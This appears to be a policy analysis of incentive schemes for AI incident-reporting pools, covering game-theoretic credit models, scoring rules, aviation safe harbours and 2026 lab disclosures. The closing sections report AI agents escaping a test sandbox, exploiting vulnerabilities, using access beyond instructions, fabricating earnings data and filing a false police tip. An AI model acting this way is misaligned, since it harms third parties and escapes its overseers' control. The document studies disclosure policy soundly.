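*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders that they had software to patch, but also revealed to competitors that someone had built a model that could find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards, though Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement affected OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that labs respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reports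 that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The model has two labs, and events happen in this order:

1. Lab A runs a safety evaluation, which may produce verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research has reached an advance that B could still catch up with. Only A knows these things, or what a report would cost it to prepare. That cost, k, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.
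2. If A has found a hazard, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. The warning proves that the hazard exists and reveals nothing else directly.
3. If there is a warning, outside defenders act on it, for example by patching software.
4. Lab B sees whether A published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

If lab A publishes a warning, it receives a return b minus a cost k. The return is the value to A of the defenders' work plus any outside reward, which Ding calls a subsidy. Credit from a pool would play the same role as the subsidy. If B accelerates, A loses K_H if A has made the advance and K_L if it hasn't. K_H is larger because a lab that has made the advance has a lead to lose.

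B gains more from accelerating if A is ahead, but a confirmed hazard makes rushing more dangerous for B too. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least some threshold u. Let q be the share of hazards that advanced labs find. If q is no greater than u, warnings never cause acceleration. If q is greater than u, the chance that a warning makes B accelerate is

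x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1

where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

A lab reports when its cost of reporting is below b minus its expected loss from acceleration. Advanced labs therefore report at a rate of (b − K_H x) / C, and the others at a rate of (b − K_L x) / C.

If q = 0.6, u = 0.4, the losses are 3 and 1, and C = 10, then b† is 4.6. With a return of 2.3, x is 50%, and advanced labs report 8% of hazards while other labs report 18%. On average, 100 hazards produce 12 warnings, of which 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 come from advanced labs. After a warning from A, B therefore puts the chance that A is advanced at 4.8/12, or exactly 0.4.

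B accelerates only some of the time because neither always accelerating nor never accelerating would be stable. If B never accelerated, all labs would report at the same rate. B would then put the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab at 0.6, and would do better by accelerating. If B always accelerated, advanced labs would lose 3 and gain only 2.3 by reporting, so they would stop. Every warning would then come from a lab with no advance, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

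Increasing the return to 3.45 raises the reporting rates to 12% and 27%, and the chance of acceleration to 75%. Warnings increase from 12 to 18 per 100 hazards, but the number that trigger acceleration more than doubles, from 6 to 13.5. B's belief remains 0.4 because B accelerates just often enough to deter some of the advanced labs that the larger reward would otherwise attract. Someone who judged the credit scheme by reading the warnings would find more of them, all true and from the same mix of labs, but would miss that B accelerates more often in response.

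### How much credit is safe

Ding adds an accident that would hurt both labs. In the paper's numerical illustration, a warning lowers the probability of the accident by 3 percentage points, acceleration raises it by 4 percentage points when there is a hazard, and the accident would cost A 25 units. These figures also fit the example above. The defenders' work is worth 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 units to A, and credit makes up the rest of the return.

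| Credit | Return to A | Advanced labs that report | Other labs that report | Warnings that make B accelerate | Change in accident risk per hazard, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16% | −0.092 |
| 0.975 | 1.725 | 6% | 13.5% | 37.5% | −0.135 |
| 1.55 | 2.3 | 8% | 18% | 50% | −0.120 |
| 2.7 | 3.45 | 12% | 27% | 75% | 0 |
| 3.85 | 4.6 | 16% | 36% | 100% | +0.240 |

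A small credit makes the accident less likely because labs issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld. The best credit here is 0.975. If the credit is above 2.7, the labs would be safer if nobody could issue warnings.

Without credit, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. A publishes only if it values the added safety more than the cost of the report and the harm from B's response, so the warning must prevent more danger than it causes. With credit, A may publish for the money even if the warning raises the risk. Ding finds that some credit still helps if A would bear only a small part of the loss from an accident, but the best credit is zero if A's share is large enough.

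Reporting reduces accident risk much more if A can also use a confidential channel that B can't see. Suppose that channel reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3, and that reports through either channel earn the same credit of 1.55. Some advanced labs then report confidentially. The chance that a public warning makes B accelerate falls from 50% to about 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.12 to 0.52 points per hazard. In Ding's illustration, the reduction grows more than sixfold. B's belief after a public warning again stays the same.

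Giving public and confidential reports equal credit also limits the danger from large credits. A's gain from reporting publicly instead of confidentially then depends only on the extra defenders a public report reaches. The chance of acceleration therefore no longer rises with the size of the credit, and public warnings continue to reduce risk on average.

An exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's keeps reports from the public, but its members are one another's rivals, so a report to the exchange works like Ding's public warning. To keep a report from B, a lab would have to send it through an intermediary or a public authority that alerts defenders without telling competing labs. This is feasible when the defenders maintain ordinary software, but much harder when the hazard is a flaw in AI agents generally, because the people who need to fix it work for the rivals.

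Ding's conclusions depend on there being one reporting lab, one rival and one decision each, so neither lab can build a reputation or retaliate later. They also depend on A's lead being small enough for B to catch up, because otherwise news of progress would discourage B. The warning must contain no technical detail, whereas real reports often help competitors directly.

Other assumptions matter less. Credit can raise both reporting and acceleration even if reporting costs aren't evenly spread. If rivals have different costs of accelerating, their belief rises slightly with the credit instead of staying fixed, but by less than it would if their behaviour didn't change. The accident figures exclude any benefit from faster research and the cost of raising the money for the credit. None of the numbers are estimates from real labs, so the model can't be used to set the size of a pool's credit.

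Shapley credit requires a value function that exists before the pool pays anyone, but here a warning's worth depends on how much the pool pays for it. Suppose the pool values a warning at 1 unit for each percentage point by which it lowers accident risk, and only A knows about the hazard, so A's Shapley credit is the warning's full worth. When the pool pays no credit, the average warning lowers the risk by 2.35 points. If the pool then pays 2.35 units per warning, B accelerates after 67% of warnings, and the average warning lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, so the pool pays almost eight times what the warning is worth. A credit of about 1.26 would match the worth of the warnings it produced, but the pool could find that figure only by predicting how B would respond. Even that credit is higher than the 0.975 that minimises the risk.

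## Credit rules designed to make honest reporting pay

Shapley credit alone doesn't make labs report honestly. Three papers from 2026 propose rewards meant to make honesty the best choice. They concern organisations that train a model together, companies that compete on the quality of their predictions, and banks that look for money launderers. None deals with AI incidents, so applying them to a shared incident database takes some extrapolation.

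### Scoring data against a hidden validation set

A contributor who knows exactly how a pool will score its data can tailor the data to the score. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, therefore score data against a validation set, a collection of test cases, that no contributor has seen. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The contributors agree on a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to outcomes and updates them as data arrives. A trusted mediator sets aside the hidden validation set T*.
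2. Each contributor submits one dataset.
3. For every group S, the mediator updates the model with the group's data D_S and measures how much this improves the log of the probability it gives to the hidden cases: v(S) = log p(T* | D_S) − log p(T*).
4. The mediator applies the Shapley value, or another semivalue, to v.

A semivalue is a weighted average of a contributor's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the group. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are both semivalues.

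Suppose the hidden set contains a single incident, and two labs submit data that affects how likely the model thought it was.

| Data used | Probability of the hidden incident | Worth (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lab 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Lab 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both labs | 0.4 | 1.39 |

Lab 1 adds 0.69 if it joins first and 1.39 if it joins second, so its Shapley credit is the average, about 1.04. Lab 2 adds nothing if it joins first and 0.69 if it joins second, so its credit is about 0.35. Lab 2's data is useless alone but doubles the probability when added to lab 1's.

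The logarithm rewards honest reporting. Suppose lab 1 is the only contributor, and its data, reported honestly, implies a 20% chance that the hidden case is an incident. It could instead submit nothing, or pad its data until the model gives a probability of 40%.

| Lab 1 submits | Model's probability | Credit if it is an incident | Credit if it isn't | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
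| Honest data | 20% | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.044 |
| Padded data | 40% | 1.39 | −0.41 | −0.047 |

Padding doubles lab 1's credit when the incident is real, but that happens only one time in five. The rest of the time, lab 1 loses more than three times as much. No submission earns more credit on average than the honest one. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Sim and colleagues prove that the property carries over to Shapley credit. A lab's credit is a weighted sum of the worth of groups that include it, minus a weighted sum of the worth of groups that don't. The lab can't affect the worth of groups it isn't in, and honest data gives the highest expected worth for every group it is in. So if the other labs are honest, a lab maximises its expected credit by being honest too. With the Shapley value, this honest equilibrium also gives the highest expected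 total credit, so the labs have no reason to coordinate on a different one.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- All contributors accept the model, including its starting probabilities and how each one's data relates to it.
- The hidden cases really do come from the process that the model describes.
- Each contributor believes the same of the others' data, which normally means believing that they are honest.
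- Each contributor submits under one name.

Crediting each dataset by its value on its own would remove the need to believe that others are honest, but it would give redundant data too much credit. In one of the paper's tests, one contributor had 400 records, another had 300 different ones, and a third had 250 that duplicated part of the first contributor's set. Valued on their own, the duplicates scored slightly higher than the second contributor's records, at 0.135 against 0.131. Shapley credit reversed the order, giving 0.042 to the duplicates and 0.049 to the second contributor's records.

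### What the experiments found

Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on an artificial dataset and on real data about heart disease, power plants and blood cells. The main tests had three contributors, one of whom either submitted honest data or tried one of five tricks: submitting only half its data, submitting three copies of it, mislabelling outcomes, adding noise to the inputs, or including invented records. On three of the four datasets, that contributor received the most Shapley credit when it was honest.

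The exception was the blood-cell data, where duplication earned slightly more. In a version with six contributors, the one submitting copies earned an average of 1.167, compared with 1.160 for honest reporting. According to the paper, the model started out too uncertain, so the false confidence from the copies improved its predictions. An incident pool could easily have the same problem, because nobody has good starting estimates of how often AI agents fail in particular ways.

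Honest reporting also stopped being the best strategy when the hidden cases were noisy enough. Submitting half the data, or mislabelled data, then sometimes scored better because it lowered the model's confidence. A contributor could also score better by duplicating its honest data when another contributor's data was badly corrupted, because the copies outweighed the errors. A lab that suspects a competitor of filing badly corrupted reports would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its own evidence.

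### Finding hidden cases for rare incidents

Researchers with about a thousand patient records can set aside 300 of them, but an incident pool may have only a few dozen serious incidents, and the labs where they happened already know about them.

The pool could wait and score reports against next year's incidents. Labs can't know these incidents in advance, but they can influence which ones anyone hears about. The scoring rule would also penalize lab 1 for a false alarm if its warning prevented the predicted incident.

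Government evaluators could instead provoke failures in a secure test environment and keep the results secret. This would supply more cases, and the evaluators could test old versions of the agents so that a warning didn't affect the result. But labs would earn credit for predicting the failures that evaluators thought to look for, and a report of something nobody had imagined might earn nothing.

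Either way, the pool would need a lot of cases, because with only a handful, who got paid would depend largely on luck. Lab 1's honest data earned an average of 0.044 per case, but the standard deviation was 0.32, about seven times as large. It would take more than 200 independent cases for the average to be twice its standard error.

Another option, peer prediction, scores each contributor's data against what the others submit. Sim and colleagues discuss a 2020 method by Chen, Shen and Zheng that rewards a contributor for how much its data raises the predicted probability of everyone else's. With two contributors, the rewards are always equal, even if one lab submits 400 informative reports and the other submits three, because under Bayes' rule each lab's data raises the predicted probability of the other's by the same factor.

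To avoid this, Sim and colleagues hold back a random part of each contributor's data and use it to test the data from all the contributors. They calculate Shapley credits separately for each held-back part, then add up each contributor's credits from every part except its own. If its own part counted, a contributor could raise its reward by adding invented records that only it could predict. Excluding that part means the method satisfies only a weaker form of symmetry, since two equally useful labs face slightly different tests and may get different credit.

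Peer prediction seems better suited to common failures than to rare ones. In the four-flaw example, only lab C reported flaw 4. If that report provides no information about flaws 1, 2 and 3, it earns no credit, even though no other lab could have supplied the warning. The method also offers little protection against collusion. If every lab leaves out the same kind of embarrassing failure, their remaining reports can still predict each other well.

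### When the reputational cost exceeds the expected credit

The truthfulness theorem compares expected credits and leaves out what a lab loses by reporting. If the pool pays 1 unit per point of score, lab 1 expects to earn 0.044 units by reporting honest data and nothing by staying silent. If reporting also causes a reputational loss worth more than 0.044 units, the lab does better by staying silent, and honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

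The pool can pay more per point, as long as it fixes the rate before it sees the data. To offset a reputational loss of 5 units, it would have to pay about 113 units per point. Lab 1 would then receive 78 units if the hidden case was an incident and owe 13 if it wasn't. Few labs would admit a failure in return for that gamble.

One lab's silence can also remove another's reason to report. In the two-lab example, if lab 1 stays silent, lab 2's data no longer improves the prediction and its credit falls from 0.35 to zero. Lab 2 would then stay silent too if reporting hurt its reputation even slightly.

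A flat fee for every report would cover the cost without the gamble, but the pool would have to confirm that the incident took place before paying. Sim and colleagues warn that guaranteeing contributors more than their costs can conflict with truthfulness, because someone with no data can submit random data and collect the money.

Budget limits weaken the incentive further. In one experiment with a cap on rewards, a contributor that submitted three copies of its data reached the cap, as it would have by reporting honestly. The 2020 scheme for graded database access divides every credit by the largest one, which undermines the proof because a lab's submission can then change the divisor as well as its own credit.

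### A contract that gives competitors equal gains

Sim and colleagues' scheme ignores competition between contributors. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, start from it. In their model, a company with n records has a precision of P(n), which is the chance that a customer who visits will accept its offer. More precise companies also attract more visitors. If company i has Nᵢ records after sharing, its market share is

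P(Nᵢ)^r / (Σ P(Nⱼ)^r + P₀)

where r measures how strongly customers respond to precision and P₀ represents competitors outside the agreement. Its profit is its market share times its precision.

Under the equal-gain contract, the company with the most records gets all the other companies' data, and each of the others gets just enough to raise its precision by the same percentage. Every P(N)^r in the formula therefore grows by the same factor, and the companies' market shares stay in the same proportion. Their profits also rise by equal percentages.

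Suppose lab A has 300 records, lab B has 100, and P(n) = n / (n + 100). Suppose also that there are no outside competitors and that r is 1.

| | A's records | B's records | A's market share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 300 | 100 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Full sharing | 400 | 400 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Equal-gain contract | 400 | 114 | 60% | 0.480 | 0.213 |
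| Contract, but B hides 50 records | 350 | 103 | 61% | 0.471 | 0.200 |
| Contract, but A hides 100 records | 400 | 129 | 59% | 0.470 | 0.232 |

Lab A would refuse full sharing, which lowers its profit. Under the contract, both labs gain 6.7%.

Either lab does worse if it hides records. If B declares only 50 records, it receives 3 of A's records under the contract instead of 14, and its gain almost disappears. If A declares only 200, it still receives all of B's data, but it appears to benefit more from that data, so it must give B more records to match the gain.

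Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a company cannot gain by under-reporting if each extra record improves precision by less than the one before, apart from a small possible gain due to rounding to whole records. That gain is at most 0.06% of profit when P(n) = n / (n + 1) and each company has at least 100 records.

The researchers tested the contract on hotel bookings from Expedia. They divided up to 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary companies and trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would choose. The contract raised profits by 8% to 68%, with larger gains when the prediction task was harder and the companies were closer in size. The measured precision curves didn't fully satisfy the proof's condition of diminishing returns, so the researchers also searched for profitable lies. A single dishonest company could gain at most 0.038%, but when two were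 dishonest, one of them could gain up to 1.4%.

These results depend on the model treating every record as a random draw from the same source, so that only the number of records matters. Incident reports aren't interchangeable, yet a lab could replace its one embarrassing report with a trivial near miss and the count would be the same. Colin-Mourre and colleagues rule out over-reporting because companies must hand over every record they declare, but a lab can easily produce more trivial near misses to hand over.

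Lab B also receives only 14 of A's 300 records. Which 14 it receives wouldn't matter if they were hotel bookings, but the 286 incident reports it doesn't receive may describe a flaw that is about to injure B's users. Reciprocity can cause the same waste in a data exchange.

The contract covers one part of reputational cost, the business a lab loses because its data improves a rival's product. It doesn't cover the loss of customers who leave because they learned about a failure. If losing those customers would cost B more than 6.7% of its profit, B would do better to stay out.

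### Paying banks for accurate risk estimates

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, study a problem closer to incident reporting. Banks can detect more money laundering if they pool what they know, but a bank that raises an alarm may face investigations and reveal information to competitors. Because the banks share the benefits of detection while the reporting bank bears many of the burdens alone, each bank has a reason to understate the risks it sees. Ni, Zheng and Birge call this compliance moral hazard.

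In the proposed scheme, each bank submits a model that estimates the probability ŷ that a transaction is illegal. Once the truth is known, y is 1 for an illegal transaction and 0 for a legal one, and the bank earns

C × [1 − (ŷ − y)²]

where C reflects the importance of the case. This is a version of the Brier score, another strictly proper scoring rule. A bank collects discounted credit for every period before the truth came out, so recognising a crime early pays for longer.

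If a bank understates its true estimate by d, it loses C × d² on average. For example, a bank with estimates of 60%, 70% and 80% for three transactions expects a credit of 2.39C if it is honest. If it cuts all three by a fifth, the formula gives about 2.33C. (The paper prints 2.357C.)

The scheme has to score legal transactions as well as illegal ones. If it gave credit only for confirmed crimes, every bank would do best by reporting 100% for every transaction.

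Ni and colleagues show that honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium when the expected long-run value of detection exceeds a bank's compliance and information costs:

V₀ / (1 − γ) × Pr(illegal) > cᵢ + κᵢIᵢ

V₀ is the initial value of detecting a crime, γ is the discount factor, cᵢ is the bank's compliance cost, and κᵢIᵢ is what the bank loses by revealing information. The result also depends on three assumptions that would be hard to meet in an incident pool.

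Scoring a bank's report requires learning the truth independently of that report. Police or auditors may uncover money laundering regardless of what the bank said about it. But if only three engineers know about a near miss and their lab doesn't report it, the pool may never learn of it and so would have nothing to score.

Compliance costs have to depend mainly on what all the banks report together, so that in a large group, one bank barely reduces its own costs by understating its risk. Reputational cost, however, falls on the lab that files the report. Suppose C is 10, a lab's true estimate is 60%, and its reputational cost rises by 0.4 units for every 10 percentage points of risk it reports. The lab does best by reporting 40%, because it loses 0.4 units of credit but avoids 0.8 units of reputational cost. If the cost depended instead on the average report of 100 labs, the lab would do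 best by understating its estimate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Finally, no member can make up too much of the group. Ni and colleagues have in mind dozens or hundreds of banks, but the Frontier Model Forum's exchange began with six companies.

The scoring formula also gives credit to labs that know nothing. If 1% of transactions are illegal, a bank that reports 1% for every transaction gets 99% of the maximum credit. If it submits the same estimates under a second name, it gets that credit again. Subtracting the score of a standard forecast would remove the credit for ignorance without affecting the incentive to be honest. Sim and colleagues' value function already does this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gave before it saw any data.

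Ni and colleagues use Shapley values to adjust the credit rate in the banking paper. They assume that detection on each link between two banks depends only on whether those two take part. The Shapley value then splits the gain on each link equally between the two banks, so each bank's value is half the total gain on all its links. A bank with many transactions to other banks can therefore deserve more credit than a larger bank with few. Multiplying a bank's scores by a weight based on this value preserves the incentive for honesty, provided the bank's reports can't change the weight.

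### How a mandate can backfire

Ni and colleagues argue that a government requirement to share can work poorly when banks compete for customers who dislike delays and frozen accounts. A bank that monitors carefully loses business to one that doesn't, so banks formally comply while sending weak signals. The shared model then learns from distorted reports, and the banks still bear the costs of taking part.

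The paper proves that when competition is intense enough, pooling without incentives leaves the banks worse off overall than working alone. The proof is less convincing than it sounds because it assumes that competition makes reports nearly uninformative and that pooling such reports detects less crime than the banks would detect alone. It also concerns voluntary pooling, but a bank in the model can stay out and keep the benefits of working alone, so the argument makes more sense for mandatory pooling.

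The results were milder in the simulations, which used artificial transaction data from seven markets. Welfare was 54% of the best possible level when banks worked alone, 62% with voluntary pooling, 56% with mandatory pooling and no incentives, and 87% with the scoring scheme. The mandate was worse than voluntary pooling but slightly better than no pooling. In a separate test, banks that worked alone missed 21.9% of illegal transactions. Pooling reduced this to 19.8% when reports were understated and to 10.4% when they were honest. The researchers imposed the understatement, so the test doesn't show how much real banks would distort their reports.

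An AI law could have a similar effect if it required labs to report near misses but gave nobody the means to check the reports. Labs could comply by filing vague reports, and other labs might test less because they trusted the shared database.

### Comparing the three mechanisms

| | Hidden validation set | Equal-gain contract | Scored risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Yes with the Shapley value, unless the pool caps payments | No, since most labs get only part of the data | No, since payments need not equal the pool's value |
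| **Symmetry** | Yes, but only a weaker form with peer prediction | Yes, for labs with equal numbers of records | Yes, for labs with identical estimates and equal weights |
| **Reputational cost** | Left out | Covers business lost because rivals' products improve | Included, but mostly as a cost of the whole group's reports |
| **One identity per lab** | Assumed | Assumed, although splitting would hurt either lab in the example | Assumed, and a second name would double the credit |
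| **Outside payer** | Needed | Not needed | Needed, usually an authority that can reduce penalties |

The hidden validation set keeps more of Shapley's axioms than the other rules. It assumes that each lab uses only one name, so it doesn't get around the theorem on false names. It also needs a payer who can accept a total not known in advance. The equal-gain contract needs no money but withholds warnings. Ni and colleagues come closest to including harm to a lab's reputation, though their result relies on a large group to dilute that harm.

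For an incident pool, the hidden validation set looks most useful for jailbreaks. Evaluators could collect hundreds of them, keep some secret, and credit labs for data that helps a detector recognise the secret ones. Admitting to a jailbreak is also less embarrassing than admitting that an agent escaped, because every lab's models can be jailbroken. An escape that only the lab knows about is a much harder case, since none of the three mechanisms lets the pool discover that a report is missing.

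## Protection from penalties as an alternative to credit

Pilots have reported their own mistakes to a shared US database for 50 years, and nobody pays them to do it. The regulator waives the penalty for most honest mistakes if the pilot reports them. An AI incident pool could rely on a similar promise, and then nobody would have to work out what each report is worth.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

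In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. TWA Flight 514 crashed that December, and according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the earlier incident had foreshadowed the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following May.

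The FAA also punishes pilots, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system. NASA has done so since April 1976, partly with FAA money, and handles a report as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report.
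2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that still exists, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a date stamp, and deletes its own copy of those details. The strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
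5. NASA adds selected records to a public database, without identifying details, and destroys the original reports.

The reporter gets two kinds of legal protection. Under a federal regulation that Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* reproduces, the FAA may not use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. But the FAA may learn of a violation some other way, for instance from a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

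- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot would lose 10 units from a suspension, and there is a 20% chance that the FAA will discover the violation without the pilot's help. With no protection, the pilot loses 10 by reporting and an average of 2 by staying silent. If the FAA only promises not to use the report, the pilot expects to lose 2 either way. The waiver reduces the loss from reporting to zero, so the pilot is 2 units better off on average by filing.

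The waiver is therefore worth more when the FAA is likely to find out anyway. At a 1% chance of discovery it is worth only 0.1 units, which may be too little to justify filling in the form. This matters for AI because the most important incidents for a lab to report to a pool are those that nobody else would discover.

### Who reports, and how often

NASA received an average of about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. By the end of that year, it had received almost 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. A scheme that gave credit only for new hazards would have given little or no credit for most of those reports, although pilots can't easily tell in advance which ones will matter.

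Penalty relief attracts reports regardless of how many the staff can use. In an older InvestigateWest article, the reporting system's director said that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports were fully processed, which included contacting the reporter and publishing a summary.

We can't tell from these figures how many incidents go unreported. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often mistake the database for a statistically valid sample. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet that year, so the drop doesn't show that flying became 39% safer.

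The waiver also influences which incidents pilots report. Suppose 100 pilots stray from their assigned altitude, which breaks a rule, and another 100 notice a confusing chart, which doesn't. If 80 of the first group report to protect their licences and only 20 of the second group report, altitude errors will look four times as common as confusing charts in the database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident reports. An insurer that calculated rates from a database skewed in this way could get them badly wrong.

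Pilots have less to gain by keeping quiet about an incident when they know that it has been recorded automatically. Many airlines now analyse recorded flight data, and some of their programmes reward pilots for writing a report when the recording triggers an alert. The same could be true of AI labs if they kept logs that outsiders could inspect. The October 2026 federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes, but it is voluntary.

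The comparison with aviation has a weakness. Aviation reports usually come from individuals whose main worry is a licence that the FAA controls, so the FAA can remove that worry by itself. A lab worries about customers, investors, private lawsuits and several governments, and no single agency can promise protection from all of them.

### Liability protection for sharing cyber threats

American cybersecurity law comes closer to what a lab would need because it protects companies from lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an exemption from antitrust law and protection of attorney-client privilege among the act's provisions. An antitrust exemption would help an AI pool, since its members are competitors.

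The law that provides this protection has lapsed a handful of times in two years. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively for one year. A stopgap then extended it to 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend it to 19 March. Companies that shared threat data during a lapse had to guess whether Congress would restore the protection.

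DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the liability protections to last through 2035. The obstacle in the Senate has been Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

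The lobbying is good evidence that companies value liability protection, but weak evidence that the protection makes them share anything useful. A company that sends a list of hostile internet addresses everyone already blocks gets the same protection as one that reveals a new method of attack, and it can still read what the others send. Companies may therefore still be tempted to free ride, even though the protection removes one reason to stay silent.

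It is also unclear how much of an AI pool the law would cover. Hoefer points out that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. A law about cyber threats would seem to fit a report of hackers trying to steal a model better than a report of a lab's own agent ignoring its instructions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic report on themselves

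In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their own incidents with neither credit nor a safe harbour (a rule that protects people from penalties or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions). OpenAI began on 21 July by disclosing that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet, exploited vulnerabilities and accessed some private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described three cases in which a Claude model had broken into an organisation's real systems, and encouraged other labs to review their own tests.

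Outside researchers then reported that OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving on the public internet, including by filling a dormant wiki with posts. The next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

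OpenAI published its framework on 16 September, along with six more incidents. Under the framework, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

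In one of the six incidents, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the data it was looking for, and made up a company's earnings figures instead. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest incident had happened the previous October.

A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A publishing deadline can't speed up the disclosure of an incident that nobody has noticed.

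Anthropic's October disclosures included a false tip about an unsolved murder, as well as the 20 visa applications that its model had filed. On 18 July, a model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages used a form on a Philadelphia police site to claim that it might have information about the murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, as ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

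The authorities criticised Anthropic for the delay as well as the tip. The White House task force on AI responded to the company's disclosures by demanding "immediate and full transparency" and help for anyone affected. It told all AI companies that reporting was "not optional", but did not say how it would punish one that stayed silent (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). At its first official meeting, a few days later, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

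### How much the disclosures cost the labs

Disclosing incidents can bring political pressure. In response to Anthropic's summer disclosures, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, sent the company a letter of questions. In a follow-up letter, the office repeated a question that Anthropic had not answered. It also noted that OpenAI had delayed its largest planned training run while checking its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same. One lab's response to an incident can therefore increase the pressure on the next lab that reports one.

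The commercial cost is harder to judge, because these accounts give no figures for lost customers or contracts. The disclosures evidently didn't stop Anthropic from approaching investors, since it filed to go public in late October, less than three weeks later. Because it was about to sell shares, it may also have had legal reasons to disclose its problems first.

The labs couldn't really have kept many of these incidents secret, so they may have lost little by reporting them. Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion, outside researchers had already found the wiki, and a British government institute revealed another hacking incident involving an Anthropic model.

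The Philadelphia tip is better evidence that labs will sometimes report voluntarily. It was in a spam folder, and the police would probably never have connected it with Anthropic. Anthropic reported it without any promise of credit or protection, although political pressure was already strong. This suggests that labs lose little by reporting some harmless incidents, or that they gain something from a reputation for candour. It is weak evidence of how labs handle more embarrassing incidents, because any they successfully hid are unknown.

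Criticizing a lab for a delayed report could discourage future reports. If criticism grows with every week between an incident and its disclosure, a lab that discovers an old incident faces more of it than one that catches an incident immediately. Punishing delay encourages labs to look harder for incidents and report them faster, but it also gives them a reason to hide any they find late.

### Safe harbours for AI labs

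*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the Hugging Face breach to find gaps in the law. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

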